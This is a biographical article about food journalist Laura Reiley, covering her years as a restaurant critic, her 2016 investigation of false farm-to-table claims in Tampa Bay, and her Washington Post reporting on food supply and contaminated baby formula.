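# Laura Reiley: her career in food journalism and how she came to write about AI

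## Restaurant critic and guidebook author, 1991 to 2015

Laura Reiley is an American journalist who reviewed restaurants for three newspapers, exposed false claims about where restaurant food came from in 2016, and later covered the business of food for The Washington Post. In August 2025, The New York Times published her essay about her daughter's conversations with the chatbot ChatGPT before the daughter died, and Reiley has since argued for regulating chatbots. She now works as a science writer at Cornell University, according to her contributor page at Ambrook.

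### Training and posts

Reiley studied English at the University of Virginia, according to Florida Politics. In *Five Answers With Laura Reiley*, an interview with the News Media Alliance, the trade group for American news publishers, she said she had wanted to be a poet until she realized how hard that would be. She had worked as a cook and server to earn money in college, so she settled on culinary school, planning to become a food writer afterwards. She took a two-year program at the California Culinary Academy.

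In *I'm the food critic that found area restaurants mislead on sourcing*, a 2016 question-and-answer session on Reddit, Reiley said she took the course to gain technical knowledge for her writing. She joked that the sequence looked like a sensible life plan only in hindsight. Her employers' biographies add that she cooked professionally but don't name a kitchen, and the only restaurant work she mentions in these two interviews is the college job. After the academy she interned at a food magazine in California, wrote for magazines for a while and then moved to newspapers.

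She says she became a restaurant critic in 1991. In the spring of 2016, Poynter, the journalism institute that owns the Tampa Bay Times, reported that she had been a critic for 25 years, starting at the Baltimore Sun. She next worked at the San Francisco Chronicle, and she moved to Florida's Gulf Coast in 2003. The biography in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* names both earlier papers but gives no dates. She probably worked at them between 1991 and 2003.

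Sources give two dates for when Reiley started at the Tampa Bay Times (the St. Petersburg Times until 2012). In the biographical note under her 2016 series, the paper listed her as its critic "since 2007", and the News Media Alliance used the same year. But Reiley wrote in the Tampa Bay Times at the start of 2018 that she would complete her tenth year as its food critic that March, which puts the start in March 2008. Florida Politics, reporting her departure in early 2019, gave her tenure as almost 11 years, which also fits March 2008. The later date is better supported. She may have been hired or begun to contribute in 2007, which would explain the earlier date, but that is a guess.

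### What a newspaper critic did

American restaurant critics of Reiley's generation tried to eat unrecognized. Rebecca Fishbein's *A Food Critic Kept Her Real Identity Secret* quoted Reiley's explanation of the custom. A stage actor may know that a critic is in the audience but seldom deals with the critic directly. A restaurateur who recognizes a critic can pile up the plate, send over the best waiter and hover, so the review describes a meal that no ordinary customer will get.

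Reiley therefore booked under other names, arrived unannounced, accepted nothing free and sent the bill to the paper. The Times explained these practices in a note beside her restaurant picks in Gulf to Bay (2017), a visitors' guide. Her author page showed a large fork instead of her photograph. Her reviews included a rating, which at the Times was out of four stars.

By then much of the profession had given up anonymity. Vandraiss's *Giving up the ghost* describes the essay in which a critic reveals their identity as a genre with its own formula by January 2015, when Jonathan Gold of the Los Angeles Times published his. Reiley showed her face in January 2018, after 27 years of anonymity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This food critic revealed her identity after 27 years of invisibility* (2018). She did so mainly because she was writing more and more about agriculture and food technology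 and wanted to be visible while she did it.

Her beat had widened as newsrooms shrank. She had been one of two food critics at the Sun and one of four at the Chronicle, but at the Times she was the only one. She described the Sun and Chronicle years to Poynter as fat times, and the Florida job as "a very complicated kind of sudoku puzzle". With no other critics to share the region, she had to cover both cheap and expensive restaurants in every part of the paper's territory and leave readers feeling that nobody had been forgotten. By 2018, she estimated, only a few dozen full-time food critics were left at American daily papers.

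Reiley compiled an annual list of the region's best restaurants for the Tampa Bay Times. The *Top 50 restaurants of Tampa Bay 2016 edition* (2016) ranked 52 places within categories. To make room for inventive independents, she left out good hotel restaurants and dropped the vegetarian and Indian categories.

Besides reviews, Reiley wrote about Florida agriculture, food waste, nutritional guidelines, genetically modified crops and food safety in the years before 2016. Stephanie Hayes, the arts and entertainment editor at the Times, told Poynter that as the industry contracted, "the job of a critic now is more than just to criticize". Staff cuts were only part of the reason. Lee Dean, for 24 years the food editor of the Minneapolis Star Tribune, said in the same article that food writers had always covered a range of subjects, but editors elsewhere in the paper now wanted the stories because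 they had seen how many people clicked on them. Reiley herself told the News Media Alliance that the Times would let writers cover a beat in depth if they could make a good case for it.

### Her manner as a reviewer

Reiley's reviews tend to open with a general idea about restaurants and then judge one restaurant by it, so readers can disagree with either the standard or the verdict. Food52 reprinted the opening of her 2016 review of Ox & Fields, in the Seminole Heights district of Tampa. She wrote that a successful restaurant consists of hundreds of small decisions that diners never notice, and compared it to a well-cut suit whose stitching is hidden. Ox & Fields also had hundreds of details, "but many are jarring and incongruous". Another piece from that year starts with a prejudice readers probably have: "You're thinking, how good can tofu be?" Food52's writer called her a gifted stylist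 and an astute critic, though in a post celebrating her place among the Pulitzer finalists.

She could be affably rude. In June 2009 she wrote about *Cooking Dirty*, a memoir by Jason Sheehan, then the critic at the Denver weekly Westword, who had long and loudly expressed his loathing of Florida. She liked the book, but made fun of the loathing and called Sheehan a caveman. Like Reiley, Sheehan had been an anonymous critic, but the Times ended his anonymity by running his jacket photograph beside her piece. Writing in Westword, he took it well and doubted she had known she was the first to publish the picture.

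Reiley reviewed Boca Kitchen Bar Market, which opened in Tampa in 2012 and promised to use local products whenever possible. She called it "local, thoughtful and, most importantly, delicious", and the restaurant put the phrase on its website. The praise reads differently in hindsight because she could judge the taste herself but had relied on the restaurant for the claim that the food was local.

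### The Moon guides

Reiley's move to Florida led her to write four travel guides for the Moon Handbooks series alongside her reviewing. James Patterson Kids' *Laura Reiley*, a copy of her author note, explains the step from restaurants to travel by saying that a food writer watches the food but also starts to notice "the folkways of the eaters and drinkers".

*Florida Gulf Coast* came first, some time after the 2003 move, and its first edition won first prize from the North American Travel Journalists Association. The book covers the coast from the Everglades to the Panhandle. The bookseller Awesome Books lists Fort Myers for baseball fans, Apalachicola for history and Sarasota for people who prefer a city. LibraryThing's catalog entry, *Moon Handbooks Florida Gulf Coast*, mentions a bird-watching tour, a guide to the best beaches and advice on snorkeling with manatees in the Homosassa River.

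Reiley then wrote *Walt Disney World and Orlando*. An earlier version of her author note, in Alibris' *Laura Reiley*, describes her turning from the Gulf Coast to the Disney resort, Orlando and central Florida.

Reiley wrote *Tampa and St. Petersburg* with Bob Jenkins, who had been travel editor of the St. Petersburg Times for 19 years. Jenkins worked at the paper for 39 years, starting in 1969, and was freelancing by the time the book's author note was written, so the edition with that note dates from about 2008 or later. According to Bookbot's *Laura Reiley*, the book covers the Salvador Dalí Museum, the Gasparilla pirate festival, nightlife in Ybor City and the Yankees' spring training, with separate itineraries for nature lovers and sports fans.

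The remaining title, *The Paradise Coast*, takes its name from a stretch of southwest Florida. Hachette UK also uses the phrase to sell a later Moon guide to Sarasota and Naples, which includes the Everglades. Reiley had finished all four books by April 2016, when the Times listed them in her biography. Hachette Book Group now credits the Gulf Coast guide to Joshua Lawrence Kinser.

### Farm-to-table, and the farm at Bern's

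"Farm-to-table" is a restaurant's claim that its ingredients come directly from farms, usually nearby ones. The term has no fixed legal definition. It is one kind of provenance claim, which is any statement on a menu, sign or market stall about where, how or by whom a food was produced. Other examples are a pig farmer's name on a chalkboard and the word "organic" next to a salad.

Some of these claims are much easier to test than others. On Reddit, Reiley contrasted "certified organic", which has a legal definition, with "local", "sustainable" and "responsibly raised", which are open to interpretation. If a claim names a farm, someone can call the farmer to check it. "Local" on its own is almost impossible to disprove because no one has set a maximum distance for it.

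Claims of local sourcing are worth money to restaurants. Fortune (2015) reported on James Birch, a Californian organic grower whose name on a menu lent a dish some sophistication, and who said he sold 80 percent of his produce in advance to leading West Coast restaurants. A restaurant can get that benefit by printing such a name without buying the grower's vegetables. In *Farm to Fable*, her 2016 Tampa Bay Times investigation of such claims, Reiley recalled noticing the sentence "we source locally" spreading across Tampa Bay menus around 2012, usually near the warning about undercooked meat.

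She first tested one that spring at Bern's Steak House, the best-known restaurant in the city. Bern Laxer, who opened it in 1956, started an organic farm in the early 1970s to supply the kitchen. The farm became part of the restaurant's legend, and new servers worked there during their training. Over dinner, a waiter described specials to Reiley as coming from the farm's eight acres. She later told Poynter it had struck her that those things do not grow in Florida at that time of year. The following week she drove to the farm and found only grass growing.

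The Times published her report in May 2012. She wrote that the farm was a field of grass and dirt with no visible vegetables, that most of the restaurant's produce came from large food-service companies, and that only a small part of it was organic. SmartBrief, a trade newsletter, put the organic share at about 20 percent in its summary. The restaurant's marketing still stressed local and organic food.

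The farm had been real, but it was closing when Reiley saw it. David Laxer, the founder's son and the owner of Bern's, planned to turn the land into a soccer complex and farm a smaller plot instead. The closure explains the bare field, but not the waiter's speech or the larger gap between the farm's reputation and its output. Laxer estimated that the farm had supplied 20 percent of the restaurant's fruit and vegetables at its peak and less than 5 percent by the time it shut down.

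The report angered Bern's, one of the biggest restaurants in the area, and gave Reiley her first experience of pushback against an investigation. Laxer told the Times that the restaurant would change its message once the new farm was established. SmartBrief treated the affair more as a shift in priorities than as a deception, and discussed it alongside a recent interview in which the chefs Thomas Keller and Andoni Luis Aduriz had ranked local sourcing below the quality of the meal. That reading is generous because Bern's, unlike the two chefs, was still advertising its old priorities instead of announcing its new ones.

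Laxer's plans for the land went ahead. In October 2012 the family sold just under an acre for $1.45 million, and a convenience store was built there, according to the Business Observer's *Bern's farm to become Wawa, soccer field* (2013). The rest became part of a practice field for the Tampa Bay Rowdies, a soccer team Laxer partly owned. The farm moved to a smaller property across the road, where new employees still worked as part of their training, Hotel Online reported. When Reiley visited the new site in February 2016, she found considerably more growing than she had seen in 2012.

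Even after Bern's, Reiley was cheerful about the local restaurant scene and its young chefs in WUSF's *Tampa Bay Times Restaurant Critic Picks Top 50 For Tampa Bay Area*, a January 2015 public radio item about that year's list. She thought the "farm-to-table menu rhetoric" was becoming more of a reality.

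## Farm to Fable: the 2016 investigation and its results

The Tampa Bay Times published "Farm to Fable" online on April 13, 2016, four years after Reiley's report on the farm at Bern's. The paper released its two parts, one on restaurants and one on farmers markets, at the same time. According to Poynter, the project began that February as a look at what the markets were really selling, and it grew as Reiley made her calls. It was the first big investigation for both Reiley and her editor, Stephanie Hayes. Reiley wrote no reviews for two months while colleagues covered her beat. She admitted on Reddit that she had sometimes felt she was winging it.

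### How she checked the claims

Reiley started with the restaurants she had reviewed since the farm-to-table trend began. According to *At Tampa Bay farm-to-table restaurants, you’re being fed fiction*, the restaurant part of the Tampa Bay Times series, 239 of them were still open, and 54 of those made claims about where their ingredients came from. She sorted the menus into three piles: claims that looked doubtful, claims she wanted to check and claims that looked sound.

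Then she phoned the chefs, told them she was working on a story about sourcing and asked where they bought their food. They knew her as the local critic and talked readily, but their answers were often wrong. To check them, she called the farms, fishermen and distributors the chefs had named, and visited some of the farms. The distributors could look up whether a restaurant had bought a particular product.

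Reiley kept zip-top bags in her purse and took samples from her meals when she suspected a restaurant's claims about its fish. Bob Ulrich of the University of South Florida's College of Marine Science tested their DNA for the paper. DNA tests can identify the species, which is enough to detect a substitution, but they can't show who caught the fish or when. The "fresh grouper" in a sushi roll at Jackson's Bistro in Tampa was tilapia.

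Finally, Reiley asked the chefs about the discrepancies. She told Poynter she was surprised by how quickly they conceded and how casual they were, almost as if they didn't see that they had misrepresented anything.

### Pelagia's crab and Boca's snapper

Pelagia Trattoria, an Italian restaurant in a Tampa hotel, listed Florida blue crab on its menu. In February its sous chef, Tim Ducharme, told Reiley that the kitchen used canned crab from US Foods, a national distributor. Ulrich tested the crab with a company called PureMolecular, which identified it as swimming blue crab, a different species that comes from the Indian or western Pacific Ocean. Federal rules allow a restaurant to call that species "crab" or "swimming blue crab". When Reiley gave the chef, Brett Gardiner, the result on April 6, he said, "I'll own up to that." He called it an oversight and emailed a revised menu within half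 an hour.

Gardiner had also listed wild boar from Three Suns Ranch, whose owner said he had never sold to Pelagia. Gardiner said the listing was out of date, left over from when he bought the ranch's meat through a distributor. Both men could be right, since a rancher who sells to a distributor may not know which restaurants buy his meat.

The Times at first wrongly reported that the "local" burrata, a soft fresh cheese, at Pelagia in Tampa came from Italy. It corrected the story on April 15 to say that the cheese came from Fort Lauderdale. Since that is also in Florida, the restaurant could at least argue that the cheese was local.

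Boca Kitchen Bar Market was the more embarrassing case for Reiley because its website was quoting her old praise. "I've been had, from the snapper down to the beef," she wrote. Boca's chalkboard in Tampa listed Captain Kirk Morgan, a St. Petersburg fisherman, as the source of its red snapper and grouper. Morgan said he had never sold Boca any fish and didn't catch either species. According to *Spot the fables on these 10 Tampa Bay menus*, a Tampa Bay Times companion piece with dated notes on each restaurant, he remembered exchanging business cards with a chef while selling mullet, and the chef was disappointed to learn what he caught.

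Matt Mangone, Boca's executive chef, first told Reiley that he had bought from Morgan a couple of times. When she said Morgan denied it, he said he had bought the fish through a friend of Morgan's. She asked why the name was on the board, and he guessed that the board needed updating. Other names were wrong too. A Bradenton produce company listed on Boca's website did not sell to Boca, and the Seminole Tribe, whose beef appeared on another chalkboard, had supplied Boca in the past but was not supplying it at the time.

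Boca disputed two of the findings. Kevin Enderle, a partner in the group that owns it, told Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, a local alternative weekly, that Boca did buy Florida pink shrimp and Tecumseh Farms chicken. He said both came through the distributor Halperns', and he showed invoices to the paper. The distributor's founder confirmed that Boca was buying pink shrimp and whole chickens at the time, but couldn't say whether the chickens came from Tecumseh.

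Reiley answered in a note added to the companion piece. A sales manager at Halperns' had checked the invoices for her on February 8 and found that Boca had bought neither product from the company since the start of the year. Two other distributors had also reported no sales of either.

The dates may explain the disagreement about the shrimp. Boca could have begun buying it after February 8, in which case the distributor was right both times. But the Times reported in April, based on a two-month-old check, that Halperns' had no record of purchases "this year". It remains unsettled whether the chicken came from Tecumseh. Enderle didn't contest the finding about Morgan's fish, and he conceded that some supplier information on the website was out of date.

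Timing also complicated one finding at The Mill in St. Petersburg, where chef and owner Ted Dorsey told Reiley that the food came from within 250 miles. One seafood company he named on March 28 said it had not yet sold to him. It made its first delivery two days later, and the Times added that to its notes. The delivery did little to support the 250-mile claim, because Dorsey's quail came from Wyoming, his beef from Colorado and his trout from Idaho. He told Reiley, "Well, we serve local within reason."

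### What honest sourcing costs

Several chefs cited price in their defense. Mermaid Tavern in Tampa advertised wild Florida shrimp but served farmed shrimp from India. Its chef, Gary Moran, said the restaurant tried to buy local food but could not always do so at the prices it charged.

Rebecca Krassnoski, who sold naturally raised pork to Tampa Bay restaurants, gave Reiley the figures for one pig. Raising it to slaughter weight cost $240 to $300, slaughter cost $50 and transport another $50, so she put the total at about $400. The pig yielded 192 pounds, which she sold at $3 a pound for $576. That left a profit of $176, or a little more if the pig had been cheap to raise. She called a $200 profit a perfect day and said she was lucky to average $100 a pig. With perhaps 100 pigs a year, she made about $10,000. At $6 a pound the same pig would have earned her about $750, but she said nobody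 wanted to pay that.

Delivery costs can make small orders unprofitable. Robert Tornello of 3 Boys Farm, a hydroponic grower south of Tampa, described a three-hour round trip to deliver three $30 cases of greens at a gross profit of 15 percent. The profit is $13.50, but the driver, at $15 an hour, costs $45 before fuel.

Asked on Reddit who was at the root of the problem, Reiley blamed consumers, who she said knew too little about food and wouldn't pay what carefully raised local food costs. The cost explains why a restaurant would buy cheaper pork, but not why it would put a farmer's name on it. Jim Wood, a pig farmer in Avon Park, said chefs did that because they made more money by using his name and selling someone else's meat. His invoices now forbade restaurants to use his name except when referring to the specific item he had sold them.

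### The farmers markets

For the second part, Reiley visited a dozen outdoor markets and counted 346 vendors. Only 16 of them, less than 5 percent, sold their own produce, honey, eggs, meat or dairy, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Tampa Bay farmers markets are lacking in just one thing*. That figure doesn't show how many vendors were lying, because many sold jewelry, crafts or cooked food and had no reason to claim to be farmers. At the market in Wesley Chapel, 31 of the 83 stalls sold prepared food.

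Most of the fruit and vegetables came from resellers, who buy produce wholesale rather than grow it. Reiley traced how it usually reached their stalls. After a commercial harvest, gleaners pay the farmer a flat fee and pick what is left in the field. Pinhookers buy surplus at wholesale markets, usually produce not considered good enough to ship to distant supermarkets.

Imported produce travels further. A tomato from Sinaloa, Mexico, may cross the border at Nogales, Arizona, and go by truck to a big produce market in Atlanta or in Immokalee, Florida. Another middleman may then take it to the Plant City Farm & Flea Market, east of Tampa, where a stallholder buys it. Grocery stores have to show where such produce was grown, but vendors at outdoor markets don't, so they can peel off the stickers.

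Cathy Hume, who co-owned a hydroponic farm in Tampa, described another source. Growers and shippers send produce to Lakeland in the hope that Publix, Florida's largest supermarket chain, will choose it, and what she called "Publix rejects" end up on the stalls.

At the Lee Farms stall in Wesley Chapel, a worker told Reiley that everything came from the farm. Within 40 seconds of further questions, the worker conceded that none of it did, because the farm was replanting. The farmer, Christina Lee, said the weather had ruined her crops and she had been buying at the wholesale market. She admitted telling customers that the produce was her own, "because most people don't have knowledge about what is grown in Florida". The asparagus, which came from Peru, was a clue that not everything was local. The series' guide for shoppers, the Tampa Bay Times' *How to tell if your ‘local’ food is actually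 local*, starts by advising them to learn what grows in Florida and when.

Another vendor, Parke Family Hydro Farms, advertised local, pesticide-free produce. At the address on its Facebook page, Reiley found two acres of abandoned hydroponic racks among weeds. The owner told her that this was an old experimental plot and that he kept the real farm's location secret because of thefts. She searched the area but found no other farm. The Sarasota Farmers Market had expelled him in 2013 after its director made a similar visit.

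In *Food Lovers' Guide*, a Sarasota Magazine report, Levey-Baker (2016) wrote that only a handful of Sarasota's more than 50 vendors grew what they sold, and that two of the three biggest produce stalls were mainly resellers. This suggests that reselling extended beyond the markets Reiley visited.

She also cleared a farm that had looked suspicious. Leonard Horak of Circle 6 Farm & Ranch sold 205 dozen eggs over three market days, which struck her as too many. She drove to the farm and found about 500 hens laying about 375 eggs a day, enough in a week to cover the sales. She spent five hours confirming this.

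Market managers said they didn't check because it took that kind of effort. Georgea Snyder, who ran the downtown Tampa market, first described it as open only to producers. When Reiley pointed out the resellers, Snyder agreed that managers were responsible for what vendors told customers but said she wasn't paid enough to vet them. In Safety Harbor, where Reiley had found no farmers at all, city manager Matthew Spoor defended the name, saying that every city used "farmers market" loosely and nobody had complained. The market's manager thought the sign was wrong. By April a merchants' group had taken over the market and renamed it Market on Main Street.

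Gail Eggeman, a founder of St. Petersburg's Saturday Morning Market, had also once accepted any vendor. After she caught vendors lying, she began vetting them and now put farmers and resellers in separate, labeled areas. She also limited the number of resellers, who might sell $800 of produce in a day, compared with $400 or $500 for a farmer.

### Does "just about everyone" tell tales?

"Just about everyone tells tales," Reiley concluded about the restaurants, counting anything from outright lies to careless errors and nearly harmless omissions. Her figures don't establish this conclusion, even with so broad a definition, because the series never gives the number of false claims among the 54 restaurants. It describes about a dozen where she found or questioned a discrepancy, and she had picked some of them because of earlier trouble. Jackson's Bistro, for example, had received a state warning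 over imitation crab in 2014, though under previous owners.

The other 185 restaurants on her list made no provenance claims, so they could not have made false ones. The list was also not a random sample of Tampa Bay restaurants, since critics tend to review places that are new, ambitious or talked about. Her evidence does show that several of the area's most admired restaurants made false claims.

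Reiley also found honest restaurants. Greg Seymour of Pizzeria Gregario bought whole pigs from a local farm, made his own mozzarella and hadn't eaten asparagus for years because it doesn't grow in the area. Farmers vouched for him. He charged $17 for a 12-inch sausage pizza and worked 80 hours a week. Rooster & the Till in Tampa bought much of its food locally, including from Hume's farm, which grew crops specifically for the restaurant. Reiley told ProPublica that she knew a bunch of local restaurants that were "doing everything right".

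The Refinery, Greg and Michelle Baker's restaurant in Tampa, promised only to buy as much local food as it could. Greg Baker estimated that 70 to 90 percent of its produce was local, depending on the season. At the couple's second restaurant, he had lost money serving heritage Florida beef and stopped making local claims. He later published his own account of the controversy. According to The Southern Fork (2019), a food podcast, the account angered many people, especially those who used farmers' names without building relationships with them.

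In *Tampa's Local Food Mythology*, Dengler (2016) welcomed the exposé but doubted that any Tampa restaurant could serve local food regularly without often running out. Dengler and a friend had once tried to eat only food from within 100 miles of Tampa for 30 days. Half of that circle was sea, and finding food became a full-time job. The trade magazine Restaurant Hospitality instead assumed that Florida's climate made local sourcing easy all year. Dengler's experience is the better guide, and it agrees with what farmers told Reiley. Hume said lettuce was the only thing they could grow year-round.

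Dengler also offered a small correction. The Times had illustrated its report with a Mermaid Tavern salad named for its opposition to Monsanto, the seed company, and had traced the ingredients to a wholesaler. Dengler pointed out that the watercress on top came from a Tampa community garden run by The Well, the charity he worked with. He had an interest in keeping the restaurant as a customer, but he acknowledged that the garden could barely supply the salads and called the purchases a symbolic gesture.

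### Changed menus and a state inquiry

Five restaurants, including Pelagia and Jackson's Bistro, changed their printed menus because of Reiley's questions. Boca and Noble Crust agreed to correct their chalkboards. Chris McVety, a partner in Jackson's, told Creative Loafing Tampa Bay that inattention was the main cause of the problem there and took the blame himself. Boca hired a farm coordinator and gave diners a regularly updated list of its suppliers. Enderle said he had been planning something similar for about a year, but acknowledged that the series had forced Boca to explain its sourcing better.

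The series drew about 150,000 page views in its first 24 hours, Poynter reported. The restaurant story passed 1,800 simultaneous readers on the first day and 2,700 on the second, breaking the Tampa Bay Times's previous record of 1,200 for a single story. NPR interviewed Reiley the day after publication.

Florida's agriculture commissioner, Adam Putnam, had declined Reiley's requests for an interview. His department ran Fresh from Florida, a marketing program that let restaurants put a state logo beside Florida-grown ingredients. The program relied on restaurants to be honest, and the state had never removed one from it. Two weeks after Reiley's investigation was published, Tasting Table's *Florida To Crack Down On Farm-To-Table Liars* quoted Putnam calling restaurants' false claims about ingredients fraudulent and damaging to the Florida brand. He expected "additional actions" but gave no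 details.

In May and June, investigators for the state attorney general, Pam Bondi, began visiting and calling farmers to ask which restaurants really bought from them. One investigator told Louise Divine, a Tallahassee farmer, that his boss wanted to find out whether there was a problem. Bondi confirmed the inquiry to the Tampa Bay Times, which covered the state's response in a follow-up in late 2016. In June, the department that inspects restaurants gave its inspectors a 37-page guide with explanations of terms such as "farm-to-table" and instructions to look closely at menus and blackboards that named farms, suppliers or brands.

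The state calls it a misrepresentation violation when an inspector finds a restaurant serving something other than what it advertised. In the two years before the series, inspectors recorded 95 of these violations in Hillsborough and Pinellas counties, none of them for farm-to-table claims. In the eight months after the series, they recorded 12 for farm-to-table claims.

The state had not hired more inspectors or changed how it chose restaurants to inspect. The increase therefore probably reflects what inspectors had learned to look for rather than more lying by restaurants. Two restaurants from the series were among those cited for misrepresentation after it appeared. The Birchwood had served cow's milk mozzarella as buffalo, and Jackson's couldn't show an inspector where its "North Atlantic" swordfish came from.

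The claims remained hard to police, as a case in Jacksonville shows. Larry's Giant Subs, a sandwich chain, credited its meat to Raikes Farms, and an inspector issued warnings because the shop had no invoices to prove it. Larry Raikes, one of the chain's founders, then admitted to the Times that Raikes Farms was a food manufacturing and packaging company. In *“Farm to fable” continues*, Brown used the case to argue that even a well-staffed inspectorate would struggle, because restaurants can make food look local in subtler ways than putting a false name on a menu.

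### The Icebox suit and the 2017 nominations

In May 2018 Bondi sued Icebox Cafe, a Miami Beach restaurant with branches at airports, alleging that it had misled customers by describing its food as locally sourced and sustainable. The restaurant had advertised "farm-to-terminal" food at Miami International Airport, according to *Florida AG Files Complaint Against Restaurant*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye. Local 10's *South Florida restaurant was faking farm-to-table fare, state says* (2018) reported that much of the food came from Sysco, a national distributor, and that the restaurant had allegedly claimed a state certification as a local provider. The state asked for an injunction, civil penalties, restitution and the surrender of profits, according to Manatt's *Florida AG Tables Restaurant’s ‘Farm-To-Table’ Claims*. These accounts cover the filing but not the outcome, so the claims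 against Icebox are treated here as allegations.

Bondi's announcement, which Capital Soup republished, described a continuing inquiry by her office and the two state departments that had responded to the series in 2016. The suit may have grown out of that work. But Icebox was on the other side of the state, the suit came two years after the series, and none of these accounts credits Reiley with the case.

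In 2017 Reiley was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize in criticism but did not win. She was also nominated that year for a James Beard award, one of the main American honors for food writing. The samples of her work in Food52's *Read the Work of Pulitzer Finalist Food Critic Laura Reiley* included the restaurant investigation, the shoppers' guide and the follow-up on the state's response.

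## The business of food at The Washington Post, and science writing at Cornell

The Washington Post hired Reiley in January 2019 to cover the business of food. Her last day at the Tampa Bay Times was February 14, and she was due to start in Washington on March 4. Florida Politics described the move as another loss for the Times, whose longtime political editor, Adam Smith, was also leaving.

*Washington Post hires business of food reporter* (Roush, 2019) includes the memo in which the Post's business and economics editors announced Reiley's hire. Since the announcement came from them, she was probably joining the business desk rather than the food section. The editors defined her subject as "how we grow, kill, pick, process, market and distribute everything" people eat and drink, and what it does to their bodies, the economy and the environment. They also quoted Reiley's case for the job: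 "I believe you can tell any story through the lens of food." She argued that eating is among the most democratic of human activities.

The editors praised her reporting on the threat to wild oysters as well as her farm-to-table investigation. She and Eve Edelheit had produced "Shell Game: Saving Florida's Oysters Could Mean Killing a Way of Life" for the Tampa Bay Times. The James Beard Foundation's *Here are Your Must-Reads* (2019) lists them as nominees in the dining and travel category. The category was an odd fit for a story about a threatened fishery, since one of the other two nominees was a set of food diaries from New Orleans, Portland and Chicago.

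As a critic, Reiley had mostly covered one region and chosen which restaurants to visit. At the Post she covered the whole country, and recalls, shortages and congressional hearings often set her deadlines. Her subjects included large companies and federal agencies, whose spokespeople could dispute what she wrote. In Tampa she could often check a chef's claim by phoning the farmer, but to check a federal agency's account of its own conduct, she needed inspection records and officials willing to talk.

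### Food supply and hunger in the pandemic

Reiley had been at the Post for about a year when COVID-19 disrupted the American food supply. Ivie (2020), in *Leading Food Journalist Laura Reiley Discusses How the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Changing*, an article for the anti-hunger charity Heifer International, credited her with covering weaknesses in the supply chain long before the pandemic exposed them to the public, though she could have done so at the Post for only about a year.

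Reiley discussed the disruption in an interview on WNYC, New York public radio, on May 18, 2020, and on Heritage Radio Network's food podcast *Supply Chain Woes*. The podcast covered her reporting on why food waste and hunger were rising together, why the meat industry was suffering so badly, and whether the country would run short of food.

The waste and the hunger had different causes. When restaurants, hotels and schools closed, many of the farms that supplied them couldn't quickly repackage their food for supermarkets, so some dumped milk or plowed vegetables under. Meanwhile, millions of people had lost their jobs and could no longer afford enough to eat. The meat supply was vulnerable to outbreaks because a small number of large plants slaughter much of the country's livestock, and their employees work close together. An outbreak at one plant could leave farmers with animals they couldn't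 sell and stores with less meat.

Reiley's work on hunger also involved federal food policy. In March 2021 she spoke at a session on American hunger with Tom Vilsack, the agriculture secretary, whose department runs the country's main food aid programs. The session was part of a National Press Foundation series on poverty and inequality.

### Baby formula and the FDA

In 2022 Reiley and two Post colleagues, Jacob Bogage and Kimberly Kindy, reported on contaminated baby formula and the national shortage that followed. The problems centered on an Abbott plant in Sturgis, Michigan, the largest formula plant in the country. Several infants who had drunk powdered formula made there were hospitalized with a rare bacterial infection, and two died. That February, Abbott recalled several lots of formula, including some of its Similac brand, and the Food and Drug Administration shut the plant for several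 months.

The James Beard Foundation's *Congrats to the 2023 Media Award Nominees* (2023) lists three of the team's stories as a single nomination for investigative reporting. One was about the fight to keep the bacterium Cronobacter out of powdered formula. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle points out in *Contaminated infant formula* (2026) that this problem persists because the powder is not sterile. Another was about farmworker families, for whom the shortage added to existing money troubles.

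The third asked why the FDA had not acted sooner on a warning about the plant. In October 2021, a former quality assurance worker at Abbott had sent the agency a complaint alleging that the company had held back some formula after finding microorganisms in a batch, but had released other batches without additional testing.

Frank Yiannas, the FDA's deputy commissioner for food policy and response, told the Post that he did not see the complaint for four months. "It wasn't sent to me and it wasn't shared with me internally," he said. The Post also reported that FDA inspectors had found inadequate testing at the plant in 2019, and that Cronobacter had turned up in finished formula. The agency imposed no restrictions after that inspection and did not return until 2021.

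Yiannas broke off the interview, saying he hadn't realized he was talking to a reporter. The Post responded that its reporter had left him a voicemail giving a name, position and the subject of the story. The foundation credited all three stories to the three reporters jointly, so it isn't clear whether Reiley interviewed him.

The FDA disputed two of Yiannas's other claims, according to The Hill's *Top FDA official says he didn’t see whistleblower’s baby formula plant complaint*. He had told the Post that Janet Woodcock, then the acting commissioner, ordered him to "stand down" from work on a plan to correct the problems at Abbott, but the agency denied this. He also said the FDA was still excluding him from oversight of the plant, and the agency replied that he had led its formula response group since April 1.

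The FDA did not dispute the main finding. The story appeared on May 25, 2022, the day agency officials testified about the shortage to a House subcommittee. According to their timeline, the FDA received the complaint on October 21, several employees reviewed it, and the agency began planning an inspection. It interviewed the whistleblower in December. But senior officials never received their copies because of a failure in the mailroom, probably caused by pandemic staffing problems. Fortune (2022) reported that the commissioner, Robert Califf, also blamed the mailroom in part for the agency's slowness to see the shortage coming.

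The mailroom failure explains the missing copies, but not why nobody who had read the complaint told Yiannas about it for four months. He had described both problems to the Post.

Abbott objected that there was no conclusive evidence tying its formula to the illnesses, that the formula samples it had kept tested negative, and that it had dismissed the whistleblower for serious violations of its food safety policies. No one had proved a link, and the FDA never found a direct one. However, inspectors found bacterial contamination, a leaky roof and lax safety protocols at the plant, as Fortune (2024) reported. Those findings support the whistleblower's broader concern about safety there, whatever the reason for the dismissal.

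Later inquiries mostly supported the Post's account of a slow response. In June 2024 a government inspector general reported that the FDA took 102 days to inspect the plant after the October complaint, which puts the inspection at the end of January 2022. Fortune also reported that the agency had lost a separate whistleblower complaint.

Yiannas, who had left the FDA by then, testified at a House hearing in March 2023. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023), the agency had "ignored" a whistleblower's report. If that report was the October complaint, "ignored" is too strong, because FDA employees had reviewed the complaint and interviewed its author.

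The Post's story may not have prompted any of this, since Congress was already questioning the FDA the day the story appeared. The Justice Department spent years investigating Abbott and then dropped the case, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Nestle discussed in July 2026.

### The fourth nomination and the move to Cornell

Reiley's next James Beard nomination, in 2024, was for "Climate change is pushing American farmers to confront what's next," a 2023 Post story she produced with the photographer Kadir van Lohuizen. The category was innovative visual storytelling, which emphasizes photography and design, so the nomination is weaker evidence of her reporting skill than the one for the formula stories. She also discussed how American farmers were trying to produce more with less in an interview with KERA, a public radio station in Dallas.

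Her biography at Ambrook, a farm-accounting software company that also publishes agricultural journalism, calls her a "four-time James Beard finalist" without listing the years. She was nominated in 2017 and 2019 for work at the Tampa Bay Times, and in 2023 and 2024 for work at the Post. She shared at least the last three nominations with colleagues.

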